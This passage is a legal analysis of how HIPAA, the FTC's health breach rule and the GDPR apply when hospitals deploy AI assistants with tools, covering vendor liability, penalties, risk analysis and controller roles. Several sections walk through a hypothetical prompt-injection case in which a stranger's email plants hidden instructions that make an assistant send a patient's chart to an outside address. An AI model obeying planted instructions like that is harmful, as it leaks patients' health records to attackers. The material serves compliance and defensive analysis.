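A hospital that runs a model in-house sends patient records to fewer companies, but it also has fewer companies to share the blame for a leak. If someone had tampered with the model before the hospital downloaded it, so that it sent charts to an outside address, the hospital would have to explain to HHS why its software had allowed the connection. HIPAA would give HHS no authority over the model's publisher, even if the publisher had been careless in checking its files.

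A hospital that runs the model itself but lets it search the web still sends queries to a search company. With no builder between them, the hospital itself would have to obtain any business associate agreement (BAA) with that company.

### How much of a chart the assistant may fetch

Even when every company has signed a BAA, the minimum-necessary rule (45 CFR 164.502(b)) requires covered entities and business associates to make reasonable efforts to limit PHI to what the purpose requires. Holland & Hart give the example of a provider who pastes a whole patient record into a chatbot to write one letter, which likely exceeds what the task needs. An assistant that automatically fetches the whole chart for such a letter likely exceeds it every time.

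The rule exempts disclosures to a health care provider, and requests by one, for treatment. A hospital can therefore send a complete chart to a specialist who is about to see the patient. Holland & Hart describe the exemption more broadly, as covering disclosures for treatment. Assistant builders, model vendors and search companies do not normally provide health care. A hospital might argue that the exemption still applies because these companies only help the pharmacist, who does provide care, but the wording better supports a narrower reading that excludes them. On that reading, the builder should not send the model the whole chart when a list of current drugs and a kidney test would answer the question.

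Under the rule, the hospital must decide by job role which staff need which kinds of PHI and restrict their access accordingly. It can give a treating doctor the complete chart, but it needs a reason. These provisions refer to people in the workforce, not assistants. The safest approach is to give the assistant only the access its current user has. The assistant in the hospital case can read 4,000 charts. If a nurse who looks after 20 patients can use it to open any of the others, the hospital has undone its own restrictions.

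The over-exposure that Lin and colleagues measured resembles a breach of HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule, but HIPAA is stricter than their definition. A user's wish to send the whole record does not make all of it necessary, and passing data to the model vendor counts as a disclosure to another company. A hospital assistant could therefore do well on their test and still break the rule.

In 2021, HHS proposed relaxing the rule for care coordination, which means arranging a patient's care across several organisations. The proposal covered exchanges with health providers and insurers, so it was unlikely to help a hospital whose assistant had sent a chart to a search company.

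Some records need more protection than a BAA. A hospital generally needs the patient's specific permission to share a therapist's private notes on counselling sessions, even with a business associate. The notes qualify for this protection only if the therapist keeps them separate from the main chart. Holland & Hart consider it likely improper to enter them into an AI tool without permission. A separate federal rule, 42 CFR Part 2, covers records from addiction treatment programmes, although a programme can share them with a business associate if the agreement contains additional terms. State laws add limits on subjects such as HIV status and reproductive health.

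Patients can also ask a hospital not to process their information with AI. The hospital can usually refuse, but if it agrees, it must keep to the agreement. An assistant that can read every chart then needs a way to skip that patient's, and a free-text note recording the agreement would probably not stop it from reading the chart.

### Staff who use a tool without a contract

In October 2026, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore began notifying 3,182 patients that an employee had uploaded their information to an AI tool the hospital had not approved (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*; Colon, 2026, *Johns Hopkins data exposure caused by employee using unauthorized AI tool*). Much of the detail comes from *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026), an unsigned article on a small local site, so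 it deserves some caution.

According to that article, the hospital discovered during an internal review that the employee had uploaded a spreadsheet to a public AI service. The spreadsheet covered admissions and treatment between May and September 2026 and included names, medical record numbers, dates, departments and the drugs patients had received. It did not include Social Security numbers. 星島日報's *馬里蘭州約翰霍普金斯醫院員工誤用AI工具，導致逾3000名病人個資外洩* (2026) also reported this, along with the hospital's offer of free credit monitoring.

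Under HIPAA, this was fairly clearly a disclosure by the hospital, because the employee belonged to its workforce. The hospital had not approved the tool and presumably had not signed a BAA for it. Holland & Hart note that a lack of intent makes no difference. They also warn about a mistake that is easier to make than the one at Johns Hopkins. A clinician may use a chatbot at work under a business account with a BAA, then open the same chatbot on a personal phone, where the screen may look identical but no BAA applies.

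It is much less clear whether the AI company became a business associate, but the stronger view seems to be that it did not. A company cannot easily act on behalf of a hospital that has forbidden its use, and the employee who sent it PHI had no authority to hire it. Johns Hopkins did not choose to use the company, unlike a builder that connects a search service to its own product. Still, the employee was probably doing hospital work, and on a literal reading of the test, receiving PHI that way might be enough.

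Johns Hopkins told the employee to delete the conversation and the file, and asked the AI company to delete the data. The hospital could only ask because it had no BAA, which would have contractually required the company to protect the information and report improper uses of it. The public accounts do not establish whether the company kept a copy.

Several other institutions had similar incidents that year. Weill Cornell found out about its radiology uploads on 6 September, according to *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (Stempniak, 2026). 葉 reports that it then suspended the research and asked for the data to be deleted. At the Lake Burien Transitional Care Facility, a state-run mental health facility in Washington, an employee repeatedly used a personal ChatGPT account to draft case summaries containing patients' names, diagnoses and medication.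 The state notified the families of 12 patients, and four more patients were affected at Western State Hospital.

These uploads are probably common. 葉 cites a HIPAA Journal survey in which 40% of hospital staff had noticed colleagues using unauthorised AI tools and 20% admitted using them. Actual use may be higher, since people do not always admit to breaking their employer's rules.

In all these incidents a person chose to send the data, so no tool acted without anyone's knowledge. The risk would be greater if an employee connected a personal assistant to a hospital mailbox, because the assistant could keep reading new messages and passing them to its tools long after the employee had stopped thinking about it.

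### Assistants that patients choose

HIPAA binds particular organisations, so its protection does not follow a record everywhere. When a patient downloads test results and gives them to a chatbot, HIPAA no longer protects that copy. More patients are likely to do this because new rules make it easier to send a medical record to an app.

HHS published amendments to the Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026. GAO, Congress's audit office, gives their effective date as 19 January 2027 in its review *Department of Health and Human Services*, and Gayed gives 19 July 2027 as the date by which hospitals must comply. Hospitals will have 15 calendar days to answer a patient's request for records, down from 30, with one possible extension. They will not be able to charge patients for viewing or downloading electronic records through a portal or a personal health app.

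The amendments also define such apps. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) describes a personal health application as a consumer app that no covered entity or business associate manages. A patient's right of access includes having electronic records delivered to one of these apps if the hospital can readily produce them in that form, according to Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026). The article quotes Kristen Valdes, who runs the health-data company b.well and has dealt with more than 40 patient portals for her daughter, who has a rare disease. An assistant that collects every record in one place would be very useful to someone in that position.

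An assistant that a patient chooses to receive their records acts for the patient, so its builder is not a business associate. HHS said in 2019 that a hospital is not liable under HIPAA for what an app does with records the hospital sent at the patient's request, provided the app was not acting for the hospital. If the hospital offers the assistant to its patients as its own service, the builder is a business associate, because the HITECH Act gives that status to a company that provides personal health records on a hospital's behalf.

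Two patients could therefore use the same software and have different legal protection because one got it from a hospital and the other from an app store. According to Health Data Management, one technology company can offer both kinds of service. A patient is unlikely to know which kind they are using.

Gayed reports that the amendments also let hospitals disclose PHI, without the patient's authorisation, to social services agencies and community organisations that help coordinate that patient's care. A hospital assistant could lawfully email a housing charity about a patient under this provision. If the charity then gave the email to its own assistant, HIPAA would usually not bind the charity, the builder of that assistant or the operators of its tools.

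A rule from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, covers some apps that HIPAA does not. In 2009 Congress directed the FTC to cover companies that held people's health records but fell outside HIPAA, according to the agency's notice in InsuranceNewsNet's *Health Breach Notification Rule*. The resulting Health Breach Notification Rule requires providers of personal health records and their service companies to give notice of breaches. It does not apply to covered entities, or to other companies when they act as business associates.

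The FTC revised the Health Breach Notification Rule in 2024 to clarify that it covers modern health apps. A product counts as a personal health record if it has the technical capacity to draw information from multiple sources and either the patient controls the record or someone manages it mainly for the patient. Only one of the sources has to supply health information. The law firm FKKS's *final changes to health breach notification rule* gives the example of an app that records moods and can connect to a sleep monitor. The app qualifies even if the customer never connects one.

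An assistant that imports a patient's hospital records and can also read a calendar would probably qualify as a health record. A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify because its provider can argue that it offers conversation, not a health record. That argument is weaker if the chatbot can connect to patient portals and retains the data it finds there.

Under the FTC's revised rule, a breach includes a disclosure that the patient did not authorise, even if no hacker was involved. The FTC had already taken this view in 2023, when it acted against GoodRx, a discount prescription service, for sharing users' health information with advertising companies. So if a patient's assistant puts a diagnosis and a name into a web search without permission, the assistant's builder may have to report a breach under the rule, much as a hospital would under HIPAA.

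However, the FTC's rule mainly requires companies to give notice. It has no equivalent of the minimum-necessary rule and does not require a builder to sign a BAA with each tool operator. The FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as a company breaking its own privacy promises, but a patient's protection then depends heavily on what the company promised.

The FTC's rule would also probably not have helped the 3,182 patients at Johns Hopkins, because the employee's spreadsheet was a hospital's list of its patients, not a record managed by them or kept for them. If the AI company was not a business associate either, it owed them no duty under HIPAA or the FTC's rule, although it had their names and details of their treatment.

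## Who is penalised under HIPAA, and for whose acts

HHS can penalise a company bound by HIPAA for its own violations and for those of another company acting as its legal agent, meaning on its behalf and under its control. Both grounds can apply to the same leak. If the assistant in the hospital case emails a chart to a stranger, the builder may owe a penalty for its own violation, and the hospital may owe one for the builder's.

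### What vendors answer for directly

In a 2019 fact sheet, HHS lists ten failures for which its Office for Civil Rights (OCR), which enforces HIPAA, can act against a business associate. It has no power to act against them for anything else in the HIPAA rules. Six of the ten could easily arise when an assistant's tools leak records:

- disclosing PHI in a way that the rules do not permit
- failing to comply with the Security Rule, which covers electronic records
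- failing to make reasonable efforts to limit PHI to the minimum necessary
- failing to sign BAAs with subcontractors that create or receive PHI
- failing to take reasonable steps over a subcontractor's serious violation of its agreement
- failing to notify the covered entity, or the business associate above it, of a breach

The remaining four are refusing to cooperate with an investigation, retaliating against someone who complains, failing to supply an electronic copy of a patient's records when the BAA requires it, and, in some circumstances, failing to account for past disclosures.

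The builder in the hospital case may have committed several of these violations by switching on web search. A single query that names a patient can be an improper disclosure, include more than the minimum necessary information and go to a subcontractor without a BAA. The duty to act on a subcontractor's violations applies only if the builder knew of a pattern of them.

A hospital keeps some duties whatever its vendor does. The law firm Haynes Boone, writing for employers that run health plans, explains that the covered entity must still notify patients, HHS and sometimes the media of a breach, even if a vendor or its subcontractor caused it. According to HHS, a hospital may charge patients only a reasonable fee for copies of their records, but the HITECH Act did not extend that limit to business associates. If a hospital's assistant quoted patients too high a fee, HHS could penalise only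 the hospital, even if the builder had set the price.

### When a vendor is a legal agent

Under 45 CFR 160.402(c), a covered entity is liable for violations by its legal agents, including any business associate that is one, when they act within the scope of that role. A business associate is likewise liable for a subcontractor that is its legal agent. Until 2013, a hospital could escape this liability if it had a proper contract and did not know of a pattern of violations. HHS removed that exception, so a proper contract no longer protects the hospital from penalties for its agent's violations.

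HHS explained the test in the 2013 rule. It draws on the federal common law of agency, which judges have developed through their decisions, and it has three steps:

1. *Could the hospital direct the work while it was going on?* HHS calls such directions "interim instructions", and the right to give them is what makes a vendor a legal agent. If the hospital could only amend the contract or sue for breach, the vendor generally is not one.
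2. *Do the surrounding facts support that answer?* The right to give instructions is enough even if the hospital never uses it or controls only part of the work. Calling the vendor an "independent contractor" changes nothing. Expertise matters, however. A small clinic that hires a company to strip identifying details from records probably could not tell it how to do the job, so the company probably is not its legal agent.
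3. *Was the vendor doing the hospital's work when it broke the rule?* HHS looks at the time, place and purpose of the conduct, whether the hospital could control it, whether vendors commonly do such things to perform the service, and whether the hospital could reasonably have expected it.

At the third step, a vendor can still be acting within its role when it is careless or disobeys instructions. In HHS's example, a vendor sends a health insurer more PHI than a payment requires, against the hospital's clear instructions. The vendor is probably still acting within its role, so the hospital can owe a penalty for a disclosure it had forbidden. The hospital is generally not liable if the vendor acted solely for its own benefit or a third party's, or did something never meant to serve the hospital.

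A vendor can be a hospital's legal agent for one task and not for another. HHS describes a business associate agreement (BAA) under which the vendor must make records available to patients on the hospital's instructions. That wording makes the vendor the hospital's agent for that activity.

### Applying the test to a planted instruction

Suppose a stranger emails the ward in the hospital case, and the message contains hidden instructions for the assistant to find a patient's chart and send it to an outside address. When a nurse asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant sends the chart. To penalise the hospital for the builder's part, HHS would need to show that the builder broke a rule, that it was the hospital's legal agent, and that it was acting within that role.

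*The builder broke a rule.* HHS often treats a theft of records by outsiders as an improper disclosure by the company that held them. A federal appeals court took a narrower view in 2021, when it threw out a $4.3 million penalty against a Texas cancer centre over lost and stolen devices. It read "disclosure" as an active release of information, not a passive loss. A leak caused by the planted instruction fits that reading better than a stolen laptop does, because the builder's software sent the chart. The builder could reply that the attacker chose to release it. HHS would then probably rely on the Security Rule, which lets it penalise weak safeguards without proving a disclosure.

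*The builder was the hospital's legal agent.* The company that built the assistant could be an agent, because agency is a relationship between persons and the law treats a company as a person. The software could not, so the fact that the assistant did what the nurse asked is weak evidence of agency. HHS would have to show that the hospital had a right to direct the builder.

If the contract lets the hospital order the builder's staff to disable a tool or change how the assistant handles charts, the hospital has the kind of control that HHS describes. A hospital usually lacks that control when it subscribes to a standard online product on terms it can only accept or refuse.

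HHS does not seem to have decided whether configuring or prompting an assistant counts as giving interim instructions. One argument that it does is that a settings page lets the hospital change how the service works long after it signed the contract, and every prompt directs a particular piece of work. One argument against is that a nurse who types a prompt is instructing a program, and nobody at the builder receives the instruction or decides how to follow it. The hospital also probably lacks the expertise to tell the builder how to screen incoming text, which resembles HHS's example of the small clinic.

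The case against counting prompts as instructions to an agent seems stronger. Settings are harder to classify, particularly if the builder has contractually promised to follow them. Such promises are common, partly because the GDPR requires processors to act only on the controller's documented instructions. A builder that uses the same contract in Europe and America may have unintentionally made itself the legal agent of its American hospital customers.

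*The builder was acting within its role.* It ran an assistant that summarised the ward's email, without adequate protection against planted instructions. This looks like careless performance of the hospital's work, and carelessness does not take a vendor outside its role. The hospital could argue that sending a chart to a thief benefits only the thief and was therefore conduct solely for a third party, but that argument treats the tool call as the builder's own decision. The answer would change if an employee of the builder had planted the instruction to steal records, or if the builder itself had copied every email, as the developer of postmark-mcp did.

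The least certain step in holding the hospital liable for the builder's acts is therefore whether the builder is its legal agent, which may depend on a contract clause that neither side wrote with penalties in mind. If the builder is not its agent, the hospital is still liable for its own failures. The same test applies between the builder and the model vendor. The vendor normally sells one service to everybody on standard terms, so it is unlikely to be the builder's legal agent unless prompts count as instructions.

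The test gives hospitals an incentive to give up the right to order a tool switched off, because keeping that right makes them more likely to be penalised for the builder's mistakes. Giving it up would still be a bad decision, because a hospital would lose a way of stopping a leak and would keep its own duties under the Security Rule.

### What a violation costs

The size of a penalty depends mainly on how blameworthy the company was. The table below gives the amounts for penalties assessed since 28 January 2026, from HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026). The last column comes from HHS's *Notification of Enforcement Discretion Regarding HIPAA Civil Money Penalties* (2019).

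| Culpability | Penalty per violation | Published annual cap | Annual cap under the 2019 notice, before inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know, and could not have known with reasonable diligence | $145 to $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $25,000 |
| Reasonable cause | $1,461 to $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $100,000 |
| Wilful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,602 to $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $250,000 |
| Wilful neglect, not corrected within 30 days | $73,011 to $2,190,294 | $2,190,294 | $1,500,000 |

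Each cap covers all violations of the same requirement in one calendar year. There are two sets of caps because HHS reinterpreted the HITECH Act in 2019 but has not changed the regulation. It decided that the Act set lower caps for the less serious tiers, and announced that it would apply them, adjusted for inflation, until further notice. The benefits consultancy Mercer, in *HHS adjusts 2026 HIPAA, certain ACA and MSP monetary penalties* (2026), calls it curious that the new amounts still leave out the lower caps. The 2019 notice creates no legal rights, so a hospital could not insist on the lower caps if HHS withdrew it. The White House budget office has since cancelled this year's increases (OMB, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*), so the January amounts should still apply.

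"Reasonable cause" covers a company that knew it was breaking a rule, or would have known with reasonable diligence, but was not wilfully neglectful. Wilful neglect means conscious intent or reckless indifference. After EchoLeak and the flaws that followed it, an assistant builder would struggle to claim that it could not have known about planted instructions. A hospital might plausibly claim the lowest penalty tier if the assistant's builder had switched on web search without telling the hospital.

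HIPAA penalties can be large because of how HHS counts violations. It generally counts an improper disclosure once for each person affected and a missing safeguard once for each day it was missing. Suppose a planted instruction sends out all 4,000 charts in the hospital case, and HHS finds reasonable cause. At the minimum of $1,461 per violation, the disclosures come to $5.8 million, which the published cap reduces to about $2.2 million. A year without an adequate safeguard adds 365 violations of a different requirement and at least $533,265, bringing the total to about $2.7 million. Under the 2019 caps, the total would be $200,000 before adjusting for inflation.

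HHS can set a penalty above the minimum for each violation. It considers the harm done, including harm to patients' reputations, and the company's size, finances and record of compliance. It can also settle for less, and a company can appeal a penalty to an administrative law judge.

None of the penalty money goes to the patients. The HITECH Act required HHS to write a rule within three years for sharing penalties with the people harmed. HHS now expects to propose one in November 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

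### Why risk analysis decides most cases

The Security Rule requires every covered entity and business associate to assess, accurately and thoroughly, the risks to the electronic PHI it holds. Failure to do this "risk analysis" properly is the violation HHS alleges most often. According to *OCR announces 11th and 12th Risk Analysis Initiative enforcement actions*, an alert from the law firm McDonald Hopkins, 16 settlements between January and August 2025 involved this allegation. So did all four settlements that HHS announced together in April 2026.

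The duty to carry out a risk analysis is unusually easy to enforce. HHS can ask for the analysis and check whether it exists and what it covers, without establishing how an intruder got in or which company was to blame. The hospital and its vendor each owe their own analysis, so neither can excuse a missing one by blaming the other. The figures also reflect HHS's choice to run an enforcement programme dedicated to risk analysis, which would be expected to find failures of that kind.

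A hospital that approved an assistant as a single product, without considering its tools, would probably have an inadequate analysis. HHS advises companies to identify how PHI "enters, flows through, and leaves" their systems, to update the analysis as needed, to keep records of system activity and to review them. For the assistant in the hospital case, that advice would mean recording at least:

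- every tool the assistant can call, including built-in features that the builder or model vendor runs, and who can add or change one
- the records each tool can reach, the fields it can send out, the company that receives them and whether a BAA covers that company
- the outside text that reaches the model, such as emails and web pages, and what a planted instruction in it could make each tool do
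- the tokens stored for each connector, who holds them and what a thief could open with them
- whether the hospital can see the inputs of each tool call, and who checks them

In its analysis, the hospital should then rate how likely and how harmful each risk is, and state what it will do about it. It also has to consider tools in combination. A record lookup tool and a tool that can only send email are each fairly safe alone, but together they let an attacker use a planted instruction to send a patient's chart out of the hospital. AgentRaft, Lin and colleagues' method, starts by mapping these combinations.

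The hospital cannot finish this work without the builder's help, since only the builder may know which services a feature calls. If the builder will not disclose them, the hospital should record that as a risk and decide whether to use the product anyway. The hospital also needs to repeat the work whenever the tools change, so the contract must require the builder to report new tools, or the software must flag them.

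### What HHS has penalised

Most cases end in a settlement, in which a company pays a sum and agrees to a plan that HHS monitors, usually for two or three years. The failures in the table are therefore HHS's allegations. The earlier cases appear in HHS's *Resolution Agreements*, its public list of settlements and penalties.

| Date | Company | Sum | Main failures alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | Raleigh Orthopaedic, a clinic | $750,000 | Gave patients' X-ray films to a vendor without a BAA |
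| May 2019 | Medical Informatics Engineering, a records vendor | $100,000 | No full risk analysis before hackers reached about 3.5 million people's records |
| May 2023 | MedEvolve, a software vendor | $350,000 | PHI on an unsecured server; no BAA with a subcontractor |
| June 2023 | iHealth Solutions, a vendor | $75,000 | PHI on an unsecured server |
| March 2026 | MMG Fusion, a software vendor | $10,000 | Improper disclosure affecting 15 million people; no risk analysis; clients not told |
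| April 2026 | Consociate, a benefits administrator | $225,000 | No adequate risk analysis before a ransomware attack |
| July 2026 | OSF Healthcare, a hospital system | $552,250 | No adequate risk analysis before a ransomware attack, among other failures |
| October 2026 | Lehigh Valley Health Network, a hospital system | $800,000 | No risk analysis; no regular review of system activity; late notices |

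Vendors have been settling HIPAA cases since at least 2016, when a company that managed technology for nursing homes paid $650,000 over a stolen device that had no encryption or password, according to Mondaq's *OCR Clarifies Direct Liability For Business Associates Under HIPAA*. In 2020 a business associate paid $2.3 million over a breach that affected more than six million people. Vendors that aren't technology companies can also face HHS enforcement. The accounting firm BST & Co., for example, settled in August 2025 after a ransomware attack.

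The sums are not proportional to the number of people affected. MMG Fusion paid less than a tenth of a cent per person because HHS took its finances into account, even though its conduct was serious. Intruders got into its systems in December 2020, but MMG did not tell the health providers whose patients' details it held, so HHS learned of the breach from a complaint in 2023. A small, financially weak company that builds AI assistants might pay just as little, which weakens the threat of a penalty for the companies best placed to prevent a leak.

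Sums paid over missing BAAs have also varied widely, from $31,000 in 2017 to $1.55 million in 2016. The case closest to a hidden tool path is a settlement HHS announced in December 2018 with a Florida physicians' group that had shared PHI with what HHS called an "unknown vendor". A hospital whose assistant queries a search company the hospital has never heard of is in a similar position, except that the physicians' group dealt with its vendor directly.

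Lawsuits may cost more than HIPAA penalties. Fisher (2026), in *Ransomware Fallout*, notes that Lehigh Valley had already settled a patients' lawsuit over the same attack for $65 million, and calls the $800,000 relatively light.

No penalty so far seems to concern an assistant's tool call. The nearest case involves Serviceaide, a California company that sells AI assistants for IT support and other office work. Catholic Health, a hospital group around Buffalo, New York, gave it access to patients' records. Lopez reports in *483,000 Catholic Health Patients’ PHI Exposed Due to Unsecured Serviceaide Database* that Serviceaide learned in November 2024 that a Catholic Health database had been open on the web without a login. The leak came from an unsecured database, as at MedEvolve and iHealth, and nothing suggests that an assistant sent the records anywhere.

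Patients filed six class actions on 19 May 2025 (The HIPAA Journal's *Serviceaide Facing Multiple Class Action Lawsuits Over 483K-Record Data Breach*). Serviceaide agreed in 2026 to pay $1.8 million to settle the litigation (The HIPAA Journal's *Serviceaide Pays $1.8 Million to Settle Data Breach Litigation*). HHS does not appear to have announced any penalty against Serviceaide or Catholic Health.

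That silence is weak evidence that either company will avoid a penalty, because HHS is slow. OSF reported its attack in October 2021 and settled almost five years later, and one of the health providers that settled in April 2026 had reported its breach in December 2020. At that pace, HHS might not announce a penalty for a 2026 tool-call leak until about 2031.

### The stricter Security Rule

In January 2025 HHS proposed a Security Rule that would spell out much of what companies must now work out for themselves. Sidley's *Risk Analysis in the Crosshairs* (2026) lists its main additions, including more specific risk analyses, an inventory of technology, a map of where PHI moves, multi-factor authentication, encryption and a yearly compliance audit. These duties would apply to business associates as well as hospitals. Companies would have 240 days from publication to comply.

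An assistant builder would have to include its product's tools in the inventory and on the map, so a search service that receives PHI would be harder to overlook. In explaining the proposal, HHS says it expects a risk analysis to cover the type and amount of PHI an AI tool can access, to whom the tool discloses the data and who receives its output. Vendors would have to confirm to their customers in writing, at least once a year, that the required technical safeguards were in place, and warn them within 24 hours of activating an emergency plan. The yearly confirmation might help a hospital most, since it now often has to rely on whatever the builder chooses to tell it.

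Some of the proposal is vague. The EHR Association, a trade group for makers of electronic health records, objects in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) that it would require companies to follow "prevailing cryptographic standards" and password advice from an "authoritative source" without saying which ones.

HHS has moved its target for finishing the rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified it as a long-term action, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, which suspects that only the less controversial parts will survive. Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026) also describes a revised version as the most likely outcome. The proposal drew nearly 5,000 comments, and in December 2025 more than 100 health care organisations asked HHS to withdraw it. July 2027 may be optimistic, since HHS took almost six years to get from the proposal to the final version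 of the Privacy Rule amendments it issued in November, according to Alder's *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* (2026).

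## Controllers and processors under the GDPR when an assistant picks its own tools

If the hospital were in Madrid, the GDPR would govern the leak instead of HIPAA. The GDPR is not limited to health care, so even a translation service can have duties under it. Those duties depend mostly on who decides how to use the data, which is hard to establish when an assistant chooses its own tools.

### Who decides the purposes and means

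Under Article 4 of the GDPR, a controller is the person or organisation that determines "the purposes and means" of processing personal data, alone or with others. Processing covers almost anything done with the data, including reading, storing and sending it. The Madrid hospital is the controller of its patients' charts because it decides why to keep them and who may use them. The assistant's builder is its processor as long as it uses the charts only to run the assistant for the hospital. The model vendor, which the builder hired, is a sub-processor.

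Companies cannot settle who is a controller and who is a processor by writing it into a contract. According to *Opinion 22/2024* (2024), they should assess their own roles from the facts, and a regulator can check whether they were right. The opinion comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators to keep their interpretations consistent.

Two organisations can also be joint controllers. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Fashion ID, an online clothes shop whose website had a Facebook "Like" button that sent visitors' data to Facebook. The court held that the shop was a joint controller with Facebook for collecting and sending the data, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. A hospital that adds an outside search tool to its assistant could be in a similar position.

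Under the EDPB's 2021 guidelines on controllers and processors, only the controller may decide the *essential means* of processing: which data to process, whose data, for how long and who receives them. A processor can decide the *non-essential means*, such as the type of software and the details of security, without becoming a controller.

If another company runs a tool and the call to it includes a patient's details, choosing the tool also means choosing who receives those details. A processor may choose software, but the EDPB repeated in 2024 that the choice of recipients, including processors, is an essential means of processing and therefore the controller's decision.

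### What Article 28 requires of a processor

Article 28 lets a controller use only processors that give sufficient guarantees that they will protect the data, and it requires a written contract. Four of its rules matter most for an assistant's tools:

- *Documented instructions.* The processor may process the data only on the controller's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires it to do something else.
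- *Prior authorisation.* The processor needs the controller's written authorisation before it engages another processor.
- *The same duties.* The processor must impose on its sub-processor the data protection duties that it owes the controller.
- *Full liability.* If the sub-processor fails in those duties, the first processor remains fully liable to the controller.

Under the last rule, the builder cannot answer the Madrid hospital's complaint by blaming a sub-processor, but it may recover the money from that company if their contract allows it. Other articles govern fines and patients' claims for compensation.

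Authorisation can be specific or general. With a specific authorisation, the hospital approves a named company for a particular activity and period, and no answer within the agreed time counts as a refusal. With a general authorisation, the hospital approves a list when it signs, and the builder must notify the hospital of each later addition or replacement early enough for it to object. Under the 2021 guidelines, the hospital's silence can then count as approval. The builder has to point out each change, so occasionally updating a web page is not enough.

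The GDPR requires a hospital to know much more about its suppliers' suppliers than HIPAA does. The EDPB expects a controller such as the hospital to have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available at all times, even when the risk is low. Each processor should supply this information without being asked. The hospital does not have to collect every contract along the chain, but it must check the companies' guarantees, more thoroughly where the risk to patients is high.

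Under Article 28(10), a processor that breaks the GDPR by determining the purposes and means of processing becomes a controller for that processing. It then needs its own legal basis for using the data and, for health data, an Article 9 exception as well. Under the 2021 guidelines, a departure from instructions has this effect only if it amounts to a decision about purposes and means. A builder that uses patients' charts to develop a new product therefore becomes a controller, while one that forgets to encrypt a backup is still a processor, though in breach. Article 33 of Spain's 2018 data protection act explicitly treats a company that appears as a processor but uses the data for its own purposes as a controller.

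### The Spanish regulator's method

Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, has applied the GDPR's rules on controllers and processors to assistants in more detail than its British or Dutch counterparts. Its February 2026 guidance, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, describes an assistant as a means of processing and part of an organisation's technical equipment, so the assistant cannot itself be a controller or a processor. The organisation that decides to use it must comply with the GDPR and manage any new risks.

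The AEPD recommends determining an outside company's role by imagining the same work done without the assistant. If a clerk at a clinic sends an insurer the cost of treatment under an insurance contract, the insurer is a controller in its own right, and it has the same role if the assistant sends the data. The clinic must then consider any extra processing the software adds, such as a model vendor's log of requests.

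Most hidden tool paths would turn up only in this last part of the exercise. An assistant that checks a drug interaction through a search engine may disclose the patient's name, which a pharmacist using a book would not. The comparison also has a limit, because an assistant with enough tools can do something very close to hiring a new supplier in the middle of a task, which a clerk does not normally do.

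The AEPD sorts outside services by what they receive and what they do with it:

- A service that receives no personal data, and cannot link the request to a particular user, has no role under data protection law.
- A service that receives no patient data but links its requests to a user, for example to remember earlier conversations, is a processor. The user is a person too, so a pharmacist's search history is personal data.
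- A service that receives personal data as part of the hospital's own work is normally a processor.
- An organisation whose records the assistant consults, or that receives data for its own work, is usually a separate controller.

If the whole assistant runs on the hospital's own machines and contacts no outside services, the AEPD sees no need for further analysis of who is responsible. Most assistants contact outside services, so the hospital must map where its data go and record each company's role. It must also update its register of processing activities and tell patients about new recipients of their data.

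The AEPD warns the hospital to look out for companies that reuse data for their own purposes, such as retraining a model. Such reuse can be lawful, but it changes the company's role. The hospital also has to reassess the supplier's terms for as long as it uses the product, because online suppliers change their terms, and sometimes the service itself, unilaterally and without notice.

### Roles for each tool call in Madrid

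Applied to the hospital case, the AEPD's method gives these likely roles:

| Tool call | What leaves the hospital | Likely roles |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a chart on the hospital's own server | Nothing | The hospital is the controller, and there is no outside party |
| Pass the chart to the model | The text of the chart | The model vendor is the builder's sub-processor |
| Search for two drug names from the builder's server | No personal data | The search company has no role |
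| Search for a named patient's kidney disease | Health data | The search company is a sub-processor if it only answers the query, and a controller for any use of its own |
| Fetch a chart from another hospital | The patient's identity | The other hospital is a separate controller |
| Email treatment costs to an insurer | The patient's name, treatment and costs | The insurer is a separate controller, and the email provider is a processor |
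| Email a chart to an address in a planted instruction | The chart | The attacker is a controller for whatever they do with it |

The query about a named patient is the hardest tool call to classify. Under the 2021 guidelines, a supplier that handles personal data may be a controller rather than a processor if handling such data is not a key part of its service. A public search engine that uses queries to improve its results fits that description fairly well, while a paid search service that promises to delete each query looks more like a processor. Some vendors' terms declare the search operator a separate controller.

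Treating the search company as an independent controller would not help the hospital much. The hospital would no longer need to authorise the company as a sub-processor, but it would need a legal basis for disclosing a diagnosis to another controller. Under the reasoning in the Fashion ID case, the hospital might also be a joint controller for sending the query. Keeping the patient's name out of the search would avoid both problems.

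The planted instruction does not change the roles of the hospital and the builder. The hospital never gave that instruction, so the builder cannot rely on it, even though the assistant treated it like a request from a nurse. Their accountability then depends on whether each of them had protected the data adequately.

### The British and Dutch positions

The UK GDPR has essentially the same rules on controllers and processors. The ICO wrote in January 2026 that an assistant's design, including which data and tools it can reach, affects how the law applies. But the ICO did not examine individual tool calls as the AEPD did.

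The ICO is firmest in its chapter *Data protection and privacy risks*, where it says that organisations that deploy an assistant keep their duties as controllers or processors. It accepts that developers and deployers lack full control over what an assistant does, but they do control whether to deploy it and how much risk to take, so unpredictability is a poor excuse. The ICO also expects suppliers to have good governance in place before they sell a product and to make sure the product suits the customer's tasks.

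This has limited weight, because the ICO describes reports in this series as "not guidance or formal regulatory expectations". When it announced the report, the ICO (2026) promised to work with developers and deployers during the year so that they would know what the law requires. The AEPD's document is closer to ordinary guidance, but it is also an introduction and does not assess whether any particular deployment complies. A Spanish hospital that followed it would have a good argument in an investigation but could still be found in breach.

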